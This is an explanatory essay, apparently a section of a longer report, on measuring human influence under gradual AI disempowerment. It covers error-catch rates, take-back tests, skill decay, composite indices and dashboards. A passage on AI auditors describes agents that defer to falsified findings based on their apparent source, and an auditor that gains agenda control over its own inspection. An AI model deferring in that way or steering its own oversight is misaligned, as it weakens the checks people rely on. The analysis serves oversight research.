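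Suppose reviewers notice 90% of a system's errors and report 80% of those, and managers fix half of the reported errors in time. The institution then corrects only 36% of all errors, even though its reviewers would do very well on a test with planted errors.

The British Post Office's Horizon accounting software was not an AI system, but it shows how much harm can follow when an institution dismisses reports of problems. Branch managers repeatedly reported shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office insisted that the software was reliable, and courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015. Auditors should therefore follow a sample of real reports until someone fixes the problem or refuses to.

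### Could people take the work back?

Delegation differs from loss of influence in that people can take back a task they have delegated. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. RAND's planned agency audits would examine how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as existing evaluations examine whether a model could contribute to a cyberattack.

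A useful test would record how many cases people could handle without the AI system, and how quickly and accurately they could do it. Suppose two offices each pass 10,000 cases a week to AI. In one, the former caseworkers still practise every month and could decide the 3,000 most urgent cases by hand. In the other, most of them have left, and those who remain could decide 200. Both offices have delegated the same amount, but the second would find it much harder to reject its AI supplier's terms.

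An institution with skilled staff may still struggle to stop using an AI system if everyone else has adapted to it. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, points out that sunk costs and the need to coordinate can make a choice hard to reverse, even if the chosen technology is not the best. One example is the standard railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway with a better gauge would still need its trains to run on its neighbours' tracks. Similarly, a court that returned to human clerks could struggle if law firms had come to file thousands of machine-written pages a day.

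#### Skills that fade

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how people lose skills as they delegate. The model assumes that learning requires practice and some existing capability, and that people forget what they don't use. It is calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, has a critical threshold, and can produce irreversible dependency.

A much simpler formula with invented numbers shows how a threshold can arise from those assumptions:

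yearly change in skill = 0.5pH(1 − H) − 0.1(1 − p)H

H is the staff's skill, from 0 to 1, and p is the share of the work they still do themselves. If they do half of it, their skill settles at 0.8. If they do a quarter, it settles at 0.4. If they do a sixth or less, it eventually falls to zero. Increasing delegation from 75% to 83% would therefore eventually reduce their skill from 0.4 to zero, even though the increase would look minor in a survey. Staff whose skill had fallen to 0.01 would need about a decade of doing all the work themselves to get back to 0.5.

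Testing individual staff could still miss a loss of shared knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which each person's learning also adds to what everybody knows, and AI advice gives people less reason to learn. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can make people better off in this model, but if AI agents are very accurate, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. This is a problem for anyone who relies on override rates, because people would rightly seldom override a highly accurate system, even while they were losing the knowledge they would need to replace it. The result is theoretical, however, and the level of accuracy at which the harm would outweigh the benefit in practice is unknown.

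Some lost skills hardly matter. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. For most travellers this is a good trade. A navy has more reason to worry, because an enemy might disable the satellites, and the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015. Take-back tests are therefore most valuable where losing the AI system, or falling out with whoever controls it, would do serious harm.

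### Combining the figures

A single index of human influence would be easy to follow, but its makers would have to decide how far strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. The same problem arises with national wellbeing, as da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, explain. Suppose two countries have these invented scores for people's influence over the economy, the state and culture:

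| Method | Country A (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Country B (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The ranking also depends on the weights. If the economy counted double in the ordinary average, Country B would score 0.68 and rank above Country A, but if culture counted double, it would score 0.48 and rank below. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on ten fictitious countries and found that most gave similar rankings. The rankings differed mainly for countries with unbalanced scores and for methods that derived the weights from the data. A country where AI had transformed one system before the others would have unbalanced scores, so its rank would depend heavily on the method.

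The choice of method also implies a view of how the three systems affect each other. If voters with a strong say in government can repair the economy through taxes and regulation, it makes some sense to let a high political score offset a low economic one. If a loss in one system spreads to the others, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the lowest score may better predict what happens next. Nobody has measured these links well enough to choose between the two methods.

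Because of such links, an index can also count one change twice. A collapse in wages would lower both labour's share of income and the share of tax revenue that comes from work, so an index that included both figures would give the collapse double weight, even if nobody intended it.

A United Nations expert group on alternatives to GDP faced similar difficulties and chose a dashboard, which presents several figures side by side. That seems wiser for human influence too, because readers could see that Country B's problem was in culture, which an average of 0.60 would hide.

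### Thresholds and targets

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as defence and critical infrastructure. Such a rule is easy to check, but an institution could meet it without preserving human influence. For example, a committee of five people and four identical AI systems has a human majority, even though the AI systems hold most of the voting power. A rule about what people can do would be harder to evade. A regulator could require a power company to show every year that its staff can run the grid by hand within two hours. Since the critical thresholds are unknown, the required level should include a generous margin.

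People may also change their behaviour to satisfy the measure, a problem known as *Goodhart's law* after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a regulator tried to prevent careless approval by requiring every office to override at least 5% of AI recommendations. Office A's system makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and its reviewers already catch them all. To reach 50 overrides, they would have to overturn 30 correct recommendations. Catch rates are somewhat harder to fake, though managers could warn staff when a test was coming. Having outside auditors plant errors without notice would reduce that risk.

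Publishing an index could itself change people's influence. Jedlička notes that descriptions of society can help make themselves true, as when a rumour that a bank is failing causes customers to withdraw their money and the bank then fails. If an official index reported that voting had stopped mattering, some people might stop voting, while others might organise to win their influence back.

### AI systems as auditors

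Nobody can read millions of decisions, so auditors will often use AI to check AI. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, for example, used a Claude model to rate them. But AI systems can also defer to bad information. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, gave AI agents false findings after they had stated a position, and how much they deferred depended on the supposed source of the findings. An AI auditor might likewise accept a wrong decision because it appeared to come from a senior official.

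An AI auditor may also share the weaknesses of the system it checks, since different models often make the same mistakes. It could then catch every error that people planted to test it but miss the ones the system actually makes. Errors found independently, such as through successful appeals, would test it better. People should also randomly select some of the cases they check by hand, because an AI auditor that chose them all would have agenda control over its own inspection.

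### The public dashboard

The website *Tracking AI Influence* presents itself as a monitor of gradual disempowerment. It has sections for key indicators and recent news, and aims to cover AI's growing influence on economic, cultural and social systems. Collecting these indicators in one place is useful, but the site's introduction does not explain how they were chosen or how much human influence a change in them would represent.

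The dashboard's stated subject is the influence of AI, so Krueger's objection applies to it. To answer the objection, the site would need figures on what people can still change, such as how often they catch planted errors and the results of take-back tests. Hardly any institution publishes these figures, so a volunteer running a website could not simply collect them. Governments or regulators would probably have to require institutions to publish them first.

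### A decline that may not be smooth

Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios wrongly assume that AI will spread smoothly and with little opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence could cause another, but Jedlička argues that they neglect the reactions that could slow or reverse the process. People often organise against a technology that threatens them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI.

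Countries would also differ, because they have different laws and political systems. Jedlička expects branching paths, reversals and sudden shifts. The paper uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden social change caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology exists.

If this is right, extending a trend in a straight line would be a mistake. Suppose AI's share of a government's decisions rises from 10% to 30% in four years. It might reach 50% four years later, but a public backlash could cut it to 15%, or a war could push it to 80% within months. A world average could also stay the same while people gained influence in some countries and lost it in others. Dashboards should therefore report countries separately, and record organised opposition and what it achieves.

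But opposition does not guarantee influence. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and does not estimate how likely each path is. Jedlička also allows that the gradual scenarios might play out for a long time before a revolt interrupts them.

A steady loss of leverage can lead to a sudden change. Suppose a city needs 40% of its trains running to function, and the share that can run without drivers rises by five percentage points a year. The drivers win every strike until that share reaches 40%, and then they lose. Counting successful strikes would give no warning of the defeat, but tracking the share of trains that can run without drivers would show it coming years ahead.
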